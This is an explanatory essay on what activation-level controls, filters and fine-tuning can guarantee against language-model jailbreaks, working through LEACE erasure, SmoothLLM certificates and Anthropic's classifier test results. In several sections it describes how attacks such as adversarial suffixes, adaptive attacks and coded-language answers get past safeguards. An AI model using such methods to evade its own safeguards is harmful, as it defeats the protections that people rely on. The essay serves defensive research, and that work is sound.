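# What activation-level control of language models can guarantee beyond filters and fine-tuning

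## Activations, behavioural controls and what counts as a guarantee

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time by computing which piece is likely to come next. The companies that build these models want to prevent some outputs, such as working instructions for a nerve agent. The familiar methods are behavioural controls. They act on the text that goes in, the text that comes out, or how the model tends to answer, which developers change by training it further on examples of good answers (fine-tuning). Activation-level control acts on the activations, the vectors of numbers that the model computes between question and answer.

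A text filter has to detect a harmful request in every disguise. If every disguise led to the same internal state, one effective intervention on that state would work against all of them. Researchers have used the word "guarantee" both for theorems they have proved about such interventions and for looser claims. Whether these guarantees are stronger than what filters and fine-tuning offer depends on the exact claim in each case.

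### From text to activations and back

Nearly all current chatbots use the transformer architecture. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model converts each token into a vector, called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), which is not large by current standards, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each, so a 100-token prompt produces about 13 million numbers before the model generates the first word of its answer.

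A layer does two things. Its attention part brings in information from earlier positions (never from later ones), and its other part, a small network called a multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms each position by itself. Both add their results to what was there before. With h_ℓ for the vector at one position after layer ℓ:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is called the residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens it to a shared memory. After the last layer, a step called unembedding converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores become probabilities, and the software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

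Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, an edit at layer 10 reaches every later layer, so one small change can change a whole answer. But layer 11 can also add back what the edit removed.

### Directions, probes and steering

A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the difference between two points gives a direction. In word vectors, for example, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", so a single direction seems to represent gender. The linear representation hypothesis is the more general claim that a concept corresponds to a direction, that the activation's component along it measures how strongly the concept is present, and that increasing this component pushes the output towards the concept.

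Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, find that language models represent only some concepts linearly. They represent the days of the week as a circle, for example. The result also depends on how researchers define the concept. In a network trained on moves from the board game Othello, linear classifiers told black discs from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% once researchers relabelled the discs "mine" and "yours". Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a linear representation has a definite meaning only for a given model, layer, concept and dataset. Any guarantee based on a direction is limited in the same way.

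A linear classifier multiplies each number in a vector by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. This divides the space of vectors in two with a flat surface. A probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, that researchers train to detect some property from a model's activations. Google uses probes in its Gemini models to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations.

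An accurate probe does not prove that a network uses the property it detects, or even that the network learned it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a property can remain in the activations as a leftover that no later layer uses. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated networks with random, untrained weights. Once the networks were about 100 units wide, a linear readout recovered the two hidden variables almost perfectly. That was a toy setting, and the paper is mainly about vision models, but the same concern applies to language models.

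Finding out whether a model uses the information a probe detects requires changing the activation and watching the output. In a simple example, Lincroft and colleagues run a model on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, copy one activation from layer 20, and paste it into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of". The model's answer changes from Rome to Paris.

Steering turns this kind of test into a control. It adds a vector v to the activation at run time, scaled by a strength α:

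h′ = h + αv

The usual choice of v is the difference between the mean activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as polite and rude ones. Directional ablation does the opposite job and removes whatever component the activation has along a direction w:

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

Concept erasure is the general name for edits meant to leave a chosen property unreadable, and ablating one direction is its simplest form.

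### Where each control sits

*SoK* (Xu, Hu et al., 2026), a systematic review of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules), sorts defences by the stage at which they act. An input filter can block a request before the model runs. The system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, is then added to the request as further text. Fine-tuning has already adjusted the weights, the numbers that determine how each layer computes and that stay fixed while the model runs. Steering and erasure act while the layers run. An output filter acts last and can block or rewrite the finished answer.

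Circuit breakers and probes that trigger refusals both fall between behavioural and internal control. All fine-tuning changes the weights and so, indirectly, the activations, but ordinary fine-tuning scores only the model's output. Circuit breakers are a form of fine-tuning whose training goal refers to the activations themselves, which it pushes away from their original directions on harmful text. Xu and colleagues classify circuit breakers as fine-tuning, but the training goal places them with internal control. A probe that triggers a refusal reads activations without editing them, so it works as a filter with access to more than the text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard of this mixed type, tested by Anthropic, that combines a linear probe with a text classifier.

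### Four claims that share one name

People apply the word "guarantee" to at least four sorts of claim. An example of each:

- A theorem about a class of classifiers: after the edit known as LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), no linear predictor of the erased concept has a lower expected convex loss than the best constant guess.
- A property true by construction: after directional ablation, the activation's component along w is zero.
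- A certificate under an assumption: a filter that re-checks a prompt with every stretch of up to 20 tokens cut out will catch a harmful request padded with one such stretch, provided it recognises the bare request.
- A measured failure rate: testers found 2 serious holes in one of Anthropic's safeguards in 226,000 queries.

Multiplying the formula for h′ by w gives w·h − w·h = 0, which confirms the ablation claim. This is arithmetic, so it holds however the prompt is worded. But it covers only one direction, at the places where someone makes the edit. Barez and colleagues warn that a model's behaviour can survive such a removal, because the same information may reach the output by another route.

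A certificate's guarantee depends on its assumption being true. The certificate in the example assumes that the filter detects the plain request, and nobody has proved that it always will.

A measured rate of successful attacks may be accurate only for the people who did the testing. Cunningham and colleagues count a high-risk vulnerability when one attack gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous target questions, with each answer scoring at least half as well for detail as an unprotected model's. Paid testers found five such vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries against a two-stage version of the safeguard, and none worked on all eight questions at close to full detail. Experts outside the paid programme later found universal jailbreaks for the same version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

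Strictly, a guarantee is a claim that holds for every member of a stated class (of classifiers, inputs or attackers) under stated assumptions. A failure rate is not a guarantee in this sense, but it may be more useful in practice than a theorem if it concerns the harm people fear and the theorem does not.

### Unreadable concepts and unreachable harms

The main source of confusion in this field is mistaking a guarantee about a model's activations for a guarantee about its behaviour. Even if no classifier in a given family can read a concept from the activations, some input may still make the model do the harmful thing.

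One reason is that the model itself is not a linear classifier. Suppose activations had only two numbers and a concept were present at the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and absent at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), all four equally common. No straight line separates the two groups, and because they have the same average, a linear probe trained in the usual way outputs a probability of 50% everywhere. But the absolute value of the sum of the two numbers is 2 whenever the concept is present and 0 whenever it is absent, and an MLP can compute an absolute value with two units. The layers downstream of an edit contain many such units, so they can detect a concept that no linear classifier can.

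The two statements also differ in scope. The first covers every classifier in a family, but it concerns expected loss, which is an average over a distribution of inputs. A prompt that appears once in a million ordinary conversations barely affects that average, but an attacker needs only one input and can choose it, possibly one far from anything in the distribution.

Erasing a concept from a model's activations may not change its behaviour in the way we want. For example, erasing the concept "this request is harmful" would presumably make the model refuse less often, if refusal depends on that concept. Making a concept unreadable is the right goal for some purposes, as when a bank wants a credit score that makes no use of gender. If the goal is to prevent dangerous answers, a separate argument is needed to show that erasing a concept would prevent them.

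The implication also fails in the other direction. A model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer, but all its concepts may still be fully readable. Unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, provides a more realistic example. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it from the model.

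### What the attacker can touch

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The capability that matters most for comparing guarantees is access, which has four levels. At the lowest level, the attacker can only write text, like any chatbot customer. At the second, the attacker can set the input embeddings directly and use vectors that match no word. At the third, the attacker can change activations in the middle of the network, and at the highest, the attacker can change the weights.

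In practice, the upper three rungs tend to come together, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets all three. They can also run the model without the developer's filters or steering steps. Researchers still test the rungs separately. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) distinguishes attacks on hidden activations from attacks that fine-tune the weights on a few examples. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of tampering against 21 open-weight models.

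A guarantee against one class of attacks covers any narrower class within it, but not necessarily a broader one. For example, every text is a particular sequence of embeddings, so a defence that held against all sequences of embeddings would hold against all texts. A defence that holds against text may still fail against embeddings that don't correspond to any text.

An attacker's knowledge of a model is separate from their access to it. They may know every weight of a public model but be able to send only text to a company's hosted copy. Knowledge lets them design adaptive attacks, which target a particular defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had first reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. A low success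 rate for a fixed list of old attacks is therefore weak evidence that any kind of control works.

### Attack success, over-refusal and the price of safety

The standard measure in these tests is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether each attempt succeeded. The ASR depends on the judge, and giving the attacker more tries at each request can raise it but not lower it. Some papers report the relative drop in ASR, which is 75% for a defence that reduces the ASR from 80% to 20%.

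Xu and colleagues point out that a trivial defence that always returns something safe-looking and uninformative can score as "robust" if ASR is the only measure. The usual check is to measure over-refusal as well, which *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines as denying a query that sounds harmful but is benign. A common example, from *aiXamine* (2025), is "how to kill a Python process", a question about stopping a computer program.

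*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests across 21 models, whose over-refusal rates ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%. A defence can therefore make a model refuse many harmless requests while giving little protection against harmful ones, and detecting this requires reporting both rates. Interventions can also make a model worse at arithmetic or slower to run.

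Any claim to have a model under control has to answer four questions:

1. What exactly does it promise: an unreadable concept, a zero component, a blocked answer?
2. For which class of classifiers, inputs or attackers does the promise hold?
3. Under what access: text, embeddings, activations or weights?
4. What does it cost in usefulness?

Directional ablation guarantees that activations have a zero component along one direction, for every input, at the layers and positions where the edit runs, against any attacker who cannot switch the edit off. Only experiments, not the algebra, can answer the fourth question.

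## What filters and fine-tuning can guarantee

Behavioural controls can also come with proofs. A well-known example is the proof for SmoothLLM (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023), a defence that needs no access to the model's internals and works with any chatbot that accepts text. In one kind of jailbreak, an automated attack finds a suffix, a string of mostly meaningless characters, that gets a model to comply with the harmful request preceding it. SmoothLLM exploits the fragility of these suffixes. Randomly changing a small percentage of their characters often cut the attack success rate by more than a factor of ten.

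### A vote among damaged copies

SmoothLLM makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each, and has the model answer all of them. A judge labels each answer as harmful or harmless. If more than half are labeled harmful, SmoothLLM returns one of those. Otherwise it returns one labeled harmless.

Let a be the chance that a single damaged copy does not jailbreak the model. The random changes to each copy are independent, so the chance that the defence succeeds is a binomial sum:

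Σ (from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N) C(N, t) · a^t · (1 − a)^(N−t)

Here C(N, t) is the number of ways to pick t copies out of N. With 11 copies, at least 6 have to be safe. If a = 0.8, this happens with probability about 0.988. If a = 0.4, the probability is only about 0.25, which is worse than the 0.4 that a single damaged copy gives. With 11 copies, voting raises the probability of a safe result when a is above 0.5 and lowers it when a is below 0.5.

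To calculate a, Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if and only if at least k of the suffix's characters change. Then a is the chance that at least k of the random changes fall in the suffix, which can be found by counting. In their Llama 2 experiments, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Damaging 10% of the prompt changes 16 characters, about 9 of them in the suffix. If two changes are enough to break the attack, a is close to 1. If the attack still works after 16 changes to the suffix, a is 0 and using more copies won't help.

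The proof also relies on the judge without showing that it is accurate. If the judge never made mistakes, the vote would be unnecessary, because the judge could block every harmful answer.

In tests, SmoothLLM did well against GCG, the widely used suffix attack it was designed for. With more than six copies of the prompt, it reduced GCG's attack success rate to below 1%, from 98% on the open-weight model Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. Random changes are less likely to disrupt PAIR, an attack that produces fluent prompts. SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, although it reduced it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. The certificate doesn't explain the PAIR results because it applies to suffix attacks.

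The model has to run N times for each question and read damaged text even when the user is honest. With 20 copies and 5% damage, Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, dropped from 76.7% to 70.3%.

### The assumption behind the vote

Is any real suffix k-unstable? Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, checked by counting how often attacks still worked after a given number of character changes. They used 500 harmful requests, two attacks (GCG and PAIR) and two small open-weight models. The ASR never fell off a cliff at some k. It decayed gradually and then levelled out. For GCG on Llama 2 with randomly swapped characters, this curve fitted the data:

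ASR(k) ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

In this fit, the last term means that about 1.3% of attacks succeed however many characters change, so no value of k makes the original certificate's assumption exactly true.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra replace it with a weaker one. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if, once k or more of its characters have changed, the attack works with probability at most ε. The original assumption is roughly the case ε = 0. The chance that one copy is safe now has a lower bound:

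a ≥ (1 − ε) × (the chance that at least k changes hit the suffix)

In the worked example, an organisation will tolerate a 5% failure rate (ε = 0.05). The fitted curve drops below 0.05 at k = 6. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and 10% damage, at least six changes hit the suffix about 98% of the time, so a is at least 0.93. With 10 copies, the binomial formula then gives a successful attack a chance of about 1 in 50,000.

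That number is too optimistic because ε is defined for one suffix and the random changes made to it, while the curve averages over many suffixes. Suppose 19 suffixes in 20 always fail after six changes and the twentieth always survives. The average survival rate is still 5%, but the vote fails every time it meets the twentieth suffix, and an attacker who has found that suffix will keep using it. Voting only protects against bad luck in the random changes, so it cannot stop a suffix that consistently survives them.

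The certificate also assumes that the attacker can't see the random changes or adapt to them while the defence is running, which is reasonable if the attacker can only send text to a hosted model. Kumarappan and Mehrotra warn that the decay curve may not hold for other attacks or for models larger than the 7-billion-parameter ones they tested.

### How large a change a proof can cover

Another approach, which makes no assumption about how fragile attacks are, is to work out how many tokens an attacker could replace before a safety detector's classification might change. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studies detectors that classify many noisy versions of a prompt, with some tokens randomly masked or replaced, and average the results.

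Suppose such a detector flags 95% of the noisy versions of a harmful request. When the attacker edits the request, some noisy versions become more likely and others less likely. Chen and colleagues find the worst possible detector by ranking the noisy versions by how much rarer they become, then marking them as flagged from the top of the list until they account for 95% of the probability under the original request (a fractional knapsack problem). If the flagged share under the edited request still exceeds the detector's threshold, no edit of that size can succeed, however the detector works internally.

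This is a guarantee in the strict sense because it covers every edit up to a stated size, but the sizes are small. On a standard set of harmful requests, the guarantee covered an average of 2.02 replaced tokens for a detector based on GPT-4o. For a detector based on Llama-3-8B, the average was 6.41, but only if the attacker's replacements stay within a region at the end of the prompt. The suffixes in Chen and colleagues' own attacks were 20 tokens long.

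Better mathematics would help only to a limited extent, because the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of changed meaning. "How do I poison a dog?" and "How do I wash a dog?" differ by one word, so a detector that provably flags everything within one word of the first question must also flag the second. Chen and colleagues similarly note that a 20-token suffix is long enough to turn a harmful request into a harmless one, which a good detector should no longer flag. The certificate is also limited to harmful requests that the detector flags in their original form.

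Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, combine voting with fine-tuning. Their defence hides a random selection of the user's tokens from the model, leaves the system prompt intact, gets a verdict (refuse or comply), and repeats this many times. If the request has n tokens, s of them stay visible and the attacker has changed R, then the chance that a copy shows none of the changed tokens is

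P = C(n − R, s) / C(n, s)

Copies that show none of the changed tokens give the same verdict as before. If every copy of the original request led to a refusal, the majority verdict therefore remains a refusal as long as P, the share of copies that show none of the changed tokens, is above one half. For a 100-token request with 10 tokens visible in each copy, P is 0.52 when the attacker changes six tokens and 0.47 when the attacker changes seven, so the guarantee covers at most six changes. With half the tokens visible, a single changed token appears in half the copies, so P is only one half and there is no guarantee. An ordinary run of the model shows all the tokens, so any change makes P zero.

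Cheng and colleagues state a looser condition, that the share of refusals minus the share of compliant verdicts must exceed 1 − 2P. As stated, this is not sufficient. If all copies refuse and P = 0.2, the condition holds (1 > 0.6). But four fifths of the copies show a changed token, and if they all flipped, the majority would flip too. Any radius calculated from this condition is probably too large.

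Cheng and colleagues' measured results do not depend on the formula. On Llama-3, the success rate of attacks like GCG fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, and the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless tasks, against 74.3% for defences that alter individual characters. Fine-tuning makes the method practical. A model that sees a tenth of a prompt often misjudges it, so they train theirs on prompts with hidden tokens until its verdicts become reliable. This training raises the share of correct votes, but the proof still comes from hiding tokens and voting.

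### Why fine-tuning has no certificate

Preference fine-tuning is a common way of teaching a model to refuse. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, mark the better one in each pair, and adjust the weights so that the model favours it. One common version minimises

−E[log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))]

where x is a prompt, y⁺ and y⁻ are the better and worse answers, and r measures how much more likely the tuned model makes an answer than the original model did. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The important symbol is E, which stands for an average over the training examples. A low average on those examples guarantees nothing about a prompt that isn't among them.

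Training does not remove the harmful answer either, because the model still gives every token a probability above zero. Fine-tuning can make a harmful answer extremely unlikely after one prompt, but an attacker can search for another prompt that makes it likely.

Checking every prompt is infeasible in practice, because Llama 3's vocabulary of roughly 128,000 tokens allows about 10^102 20-token suffixes. The methods that verify small neural networks exactly do not scale to a model as large as Llama 3. So a smoothed detector can have a certified radius of two tokens, but no radius is known for a fine-tuned model run once in the ordinary way.

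Chen and colleagues also tested such models against an attacker with full access to the model and the defence, and counted how many of 50 harmful requests the models still refused. Three open-weight models that relied on their own training refused none. Adding a filter for odd-looking text, a safety reminder or example refusals in the prompt made no difference, and no defence without randomness achieved a refusal rate above 2%.

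The randomised defences seemed to do much better. SmoothLLM, for example, still refused 62–68% of requests. Chen and colleagues don't trust these figures, because random changes make it hard for an attack to find a successful prompt even when one exists. Even if the figures are right, SmoothLLM failed to refuse about a third of requests. Robey and colleagues had reported an attack success rate below 1% for SmoothLLM, though with a different attack and judge.

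None of this makes fine-tuning useless. It may well reduce harmful answers more than steering does, but only measurement can settle that.

### Filters in service

Companies that run large chatbots rely on filters that are tested heavily but have no certificate. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the system that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its developers write a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, called the "constitution", and have a language model generate training examples from it. They then train two classifiers on these examples. One checks the prompt, and the other scores the answer token by token as the model writes it and can cut it off partway.

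Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. They had to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would work on all ten forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One apparent success came from a fault in the surrounding software, which let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had raised the alarm. The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests, so Sharma and colleagues trained a more practical version and tested it on jailbreaks that the classifiers had not seen in training. These are the figures people usually quote:

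- The ASR fell from 86% to 4.4%.
- Refusals on real user traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points.
- Running the model took 23.7% more computation.

Anthropic later reported in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that a public bug bounty had produced one universal jailbreak against this generation of classifiers. The main weakness was that the two classifiers worked separately. An answer in coded language can look harmless to a classifier that runs without the question as input.

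The successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, reads the question and the answer together. Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs, starting with their own rebuild of the older system:

| Design | Serious vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused | Added computation (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
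| Cheap classifier first, better one second | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production version, with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Only the production version uses activations. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at all its layers during every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a separate text classifier. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The probe takes little computation. On a 27-billion-parameter model it would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. It also makes different mistakes from the text classifiers, so the combination catches more than either does alone.

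Anthropic compares the new false refusal rate of 0.05% with the old 0.38%, but the rebuilt older design already refused only 0.073%. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than the probe, such as better training or different thresholds. The probe does clearly save computation.

The robustness figures are based on very few discovered vulnerabilities. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would find between three and four serious vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The successor is probably better, but one discovery in 1,736 hours of attacks is too little evidence to tell by how much.

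Some attacks also make the model worse at the task the attacker wants done. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another. This drop in performance gives people some protection, although Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that reduce it.

Anthropic argues that an attacker will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its output. This claim covers probes in general, but the red-teaming tested it only against people who could send text. Nothing in the design guarantees that the probe will fire on a harmful exchange. The 0.05% rate and the one vulnerability found are test measurements, like those reported for any text filter.

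Measured rates also go out of date. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a new classifier blocked over 99% of attempts to use the jailbreak that had led to US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That rate applies to one known technique. With the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for cybersecurity requests and accepted that its classifiers would keep blocking some harmless ones.

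Anthropic reported a stronger test in an October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. It had automated its red-teaming and compared the new system with the best human entries from bug bounties on its biological weapons classifiers, using eight questions and three generations of classifier. The automated system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. So a figure such as "one vulnerability in 1,736 hours" describes the speed of human attackers. Anthropic writes in the same document that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness" against future attackers.

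Academic defences have fared no better. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve, including both behavioural and internal ones, and most failed against adaptive attacks.

A filter can also fail because it isn't switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that Anthropic's biology classifiers had been missing from contractors' conversations with its models for 11 months. A filter's measured failure rate applies only to traffic that passes through the filter, which excludes everything people do with a downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

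## The LEACE theorem on linear concept erasure

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) gives the strongest proof about activations. It shows how to edit a set of vectors so that no linear predictor can predict a chosen concept better than a constant guess. It also proves that no other affine edit (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) achieves this with a smaller average change. The vectors need only have finite means and variances. The result holds even if whoever trains the predictor knows the edit exactly and has unlimited data and computing power. By contrast, proofs about filters mostly depend on conditions that nobody can guarantee, such as the fragility of an attack or the accuracy of a detector.

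Belrose and colleagues intended LEACE to stop a classifier from using gender or race, and to find out which concepts a network relies on by deleting them. They were not trying to prevent jailbreaks, and the theorem's statement includes no attacker who chooses the input.

### What linear guardedness means

The random vector X is the model's activation at one layer on a text drawn at random from a fixed collection. Z is the concept's label, such as the gender of the person a biography describes or the part of speech of a word. A linear predictor computes a score for each class as a + BX, where B is a matrix of weights and a is a constant vector. A loss function L computes a penalty from the scores and the true label.

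A predictor can always ignore X and use only the constant a. If half the biographies describe women, the best constant guess is 50%, and its log loss (the usual penalty for training classifiers) is about 0.693. X linearly guards Z if, for every convex loss L,

inf over a, B of E[L(a + BX, Z)] = inf over a of E[L(a, Z)]

Here "inf" is the lowest value that any choice can reach or approach. In the example, no linear predictor's average log loss is below 0.693, and linear predictors are similarly limited under squared error and every other convex loss. A loss is convex if the loss for the average of two scores is never more than the average of their two losses. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) defined guardedness using log loss, and Belrose and colleagues extended the definition to all convex losses.

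The theorem covers only convex losses, which excludes accuracy, the most familiar measure. Suppose an activation is a single number. In class A it is 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. In class B it is −1 nine times out of ten and 9 otherwise. Both classes average 0, so the theorem guarantees linear guardedness. But the rule "answer A if the number is positive" is right 90% of the time. A convex loss penalizes the rare large errors enough to cancel out this advantage, while accuracy counts every error the same.

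Real activations are probably rarely this lopsided, but the theorem doesn't rule it out. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) gave an earlier definition of linear guarding based on accuracy, which is a different condition. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about ranking, that a score can have the same average in both classes and still tend to rank members of one class above members of the other. In the example above, a random member of A outranks a random member of B 81% of the time.

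### Why equal means are enough

Write Z as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position of the correct class. Belrose and colleagues prove that the following statements are equivalent:

1. X linearly guards Z.
2. Every class has the same mean activation, E[X | Z = i] = E[X].
3. Every component of X has zero covariance with every component of Z.
4. Every linear predictor has the same average output in every class.

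The step from equal means to guardedness uses Jensen's inequality, the fact that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Suppose a predictor should output 1 for two biographies but outputs 0.2 and 0.6. The squared errors are 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40. Outputting 0.4 both times would reduce the average error to 0.36. For any convex loss, replacing each output with the average output for its class never increases the expected loss.

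Because the predictor is linear, its average output for a class is the same as its output at the class's mean activation. If the means are equal, this is a single constant for all classes:

E[L(a + BX, Z)] ≥ E[L(a + B·E[X | Z], Z)] = E[L(a + B·E[X], Z)]

The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that ignores X. So for every linear predictor, some constant guess does at least as well.

The argument uses linearity only once, to equate the predictor's average output with its output at the average input. These generally differ for an MLP, so an MLP can separate two classes with equal means, as in the earlier four-point example.

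To prove the converse, it is enough to look at log loss. The best constant guess gives each class i its base rate, p_i. If someone now changes the weights for class i slightly, the expected loss changes at the rate

p_i · E[X] − p_i · E[X | Z = i]

If this were not zero, a small step in the right direction would reduce the loss, and the constant guess would not be optimal. So guardedness requires each class mean to equal the overall mean. Also, if the best linear predictor under log loss is a constant, then no linear predictor can beat a constant under any other convex loss.

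The covariance condition is the same fact in another form, because

Cov(X_j, Z_i) = p_i · (E[X_j | Z = i] − E[X_j])

and p_i is never zero. This form is useful in practice, since covariances come from simple averages and require no training. The fourth statement is a kind of fairness condition known as statistical parity, but it applies to scores before anyone sets a threshold. In the one-number example both classes have an average score of 0, yet 90% of class A and only 10% of class B score above 0.

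### The smallest edit that works

Now consider an affine edit r(x) = Px + c, with a matrix P and a constant vector c. Adding a constant doesn't change a covariance, so

Cov(PX + c, Z) = P · Σ_XZ

where Σ_XZ is the table of covariances between activations and labels. The edited activations guard the concept if and only if P · Σ_XZ = 0. With two classes, every column of Σ_XZ lies along the difference between the class means, so P has to flatten that one direction. With k classes it has to flatten at most k − 1.

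Many matrices meet this condition, including P = 0, which erases the concept along with everything else. LEACE uses the one that minimises the mean squared edit, E‖r(X) − X‖².

The proof that it does so starts by whitening the activations, which means rescaling them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The whitening matrix is W = Σ_XX^(−1/2), where Σ_XX is the covariance matrix of the activations. For a concept with two classes, we can then rotate the coordinates so that only the first one, u₁, has any covariance with the concept. Every component of the original activation, measured from its mean, is a weighted sum of the new coordinates:

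X_j = c_j1·u₁ + c_j2·u₂ + …

An affine edit replaces these weights with new ones, a_j1, a_j2 and so on. Because the coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1, the mean squared change in X_j is

(a_j1 − c_j1)² + (a_j2 − c_j2)² + …

Guardedness requires a_j1 = 0 and doesn't restrict the other weights. The solution with the least error is to drop u₁ and leave everything else unchanged. The error in each component can be minimized separately, so the solution stays the same even if errors in some components count more than errors in others.

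In the original coordinates, the edit is

r(x) = x − W⁺ Π W (x − E[X])

where Π is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WΣ_XZ, and W⁺ (the pseudoinverse of W) undoes the whitening. From right to left, the formula subtracts the mean, whitens, keeps only the part related to the concept and unwhitens that part. The result is what LEACE removes from x.

For two classes there is a simpler version. Let δ be the difference between the class means, and let β = Σ_XX⁻¹δ. Up to scale, β holds the weights that least-squares regression would use to predict the label. Then

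r(x) = x − [β·(x − E[X]) / β·δ] δ

LEACE moves each activation parallel to the line between the class means until the regression makes the same prediction for it as for the average activation.

Take two-dimensional activations with mean zero and covariance matrix [[2, 1], [1, 2]], and suppose the class means differ only along (1, 0). The regression weights are then proportional to (2, −1), and the formula gives

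(x₁, x₂) → (x₂/2, x₂)

Whitening maps the point (2, 2) to about (1.15, 1.15). The part of the whitened point related to the concept is about (0.79, −0.21). Undoing the whitening turns this part into (1, 0), and subtracting that from (2, 2) leaves (1, 2).

The mean squared edit is the average of (x₁ − x₂/2)², which is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. An orthogonal projection would also erase the concept, but it would map the same activations to (0, x₂), with a mean squared edit of 2. LEACE makes the smaller change because it replaces x₁ with x₂/2, the best linear estimate of x₁ from x₂, instead of zero. It can do this because x₂ correlates with x₁ but has no covariance with the concept.

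This orthogonal projection is directional ablation along the difference in means. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved in *MidSteer* that such ablation is a special case of LEACE for data with mean zero and uncorrelated components of variance 1.

The pair (x₂/2, x₂) contains no more information than (0, x₂), and choosing one over the other often makes no difference. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves that if two projections remove the same directions, a linear classifier retrained afterwards without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes identical predictions on both. The smaller edit, (x₂/2, x₂), matters when the weights applied to the activation stay fixed, as they do in the later layers of a language model. Those layers were trained on ordinary values of x₁, and x₂/2 is usually closer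 to such a value than 0 is.

The smallest edit isn't always the most useful, because LEACE doesn't account for the task the activations are used for. Holstege and colleagues' method, SPLICE, erases the concept while preserving the activations' covariance with a chosen task label, which requires a larger edit.

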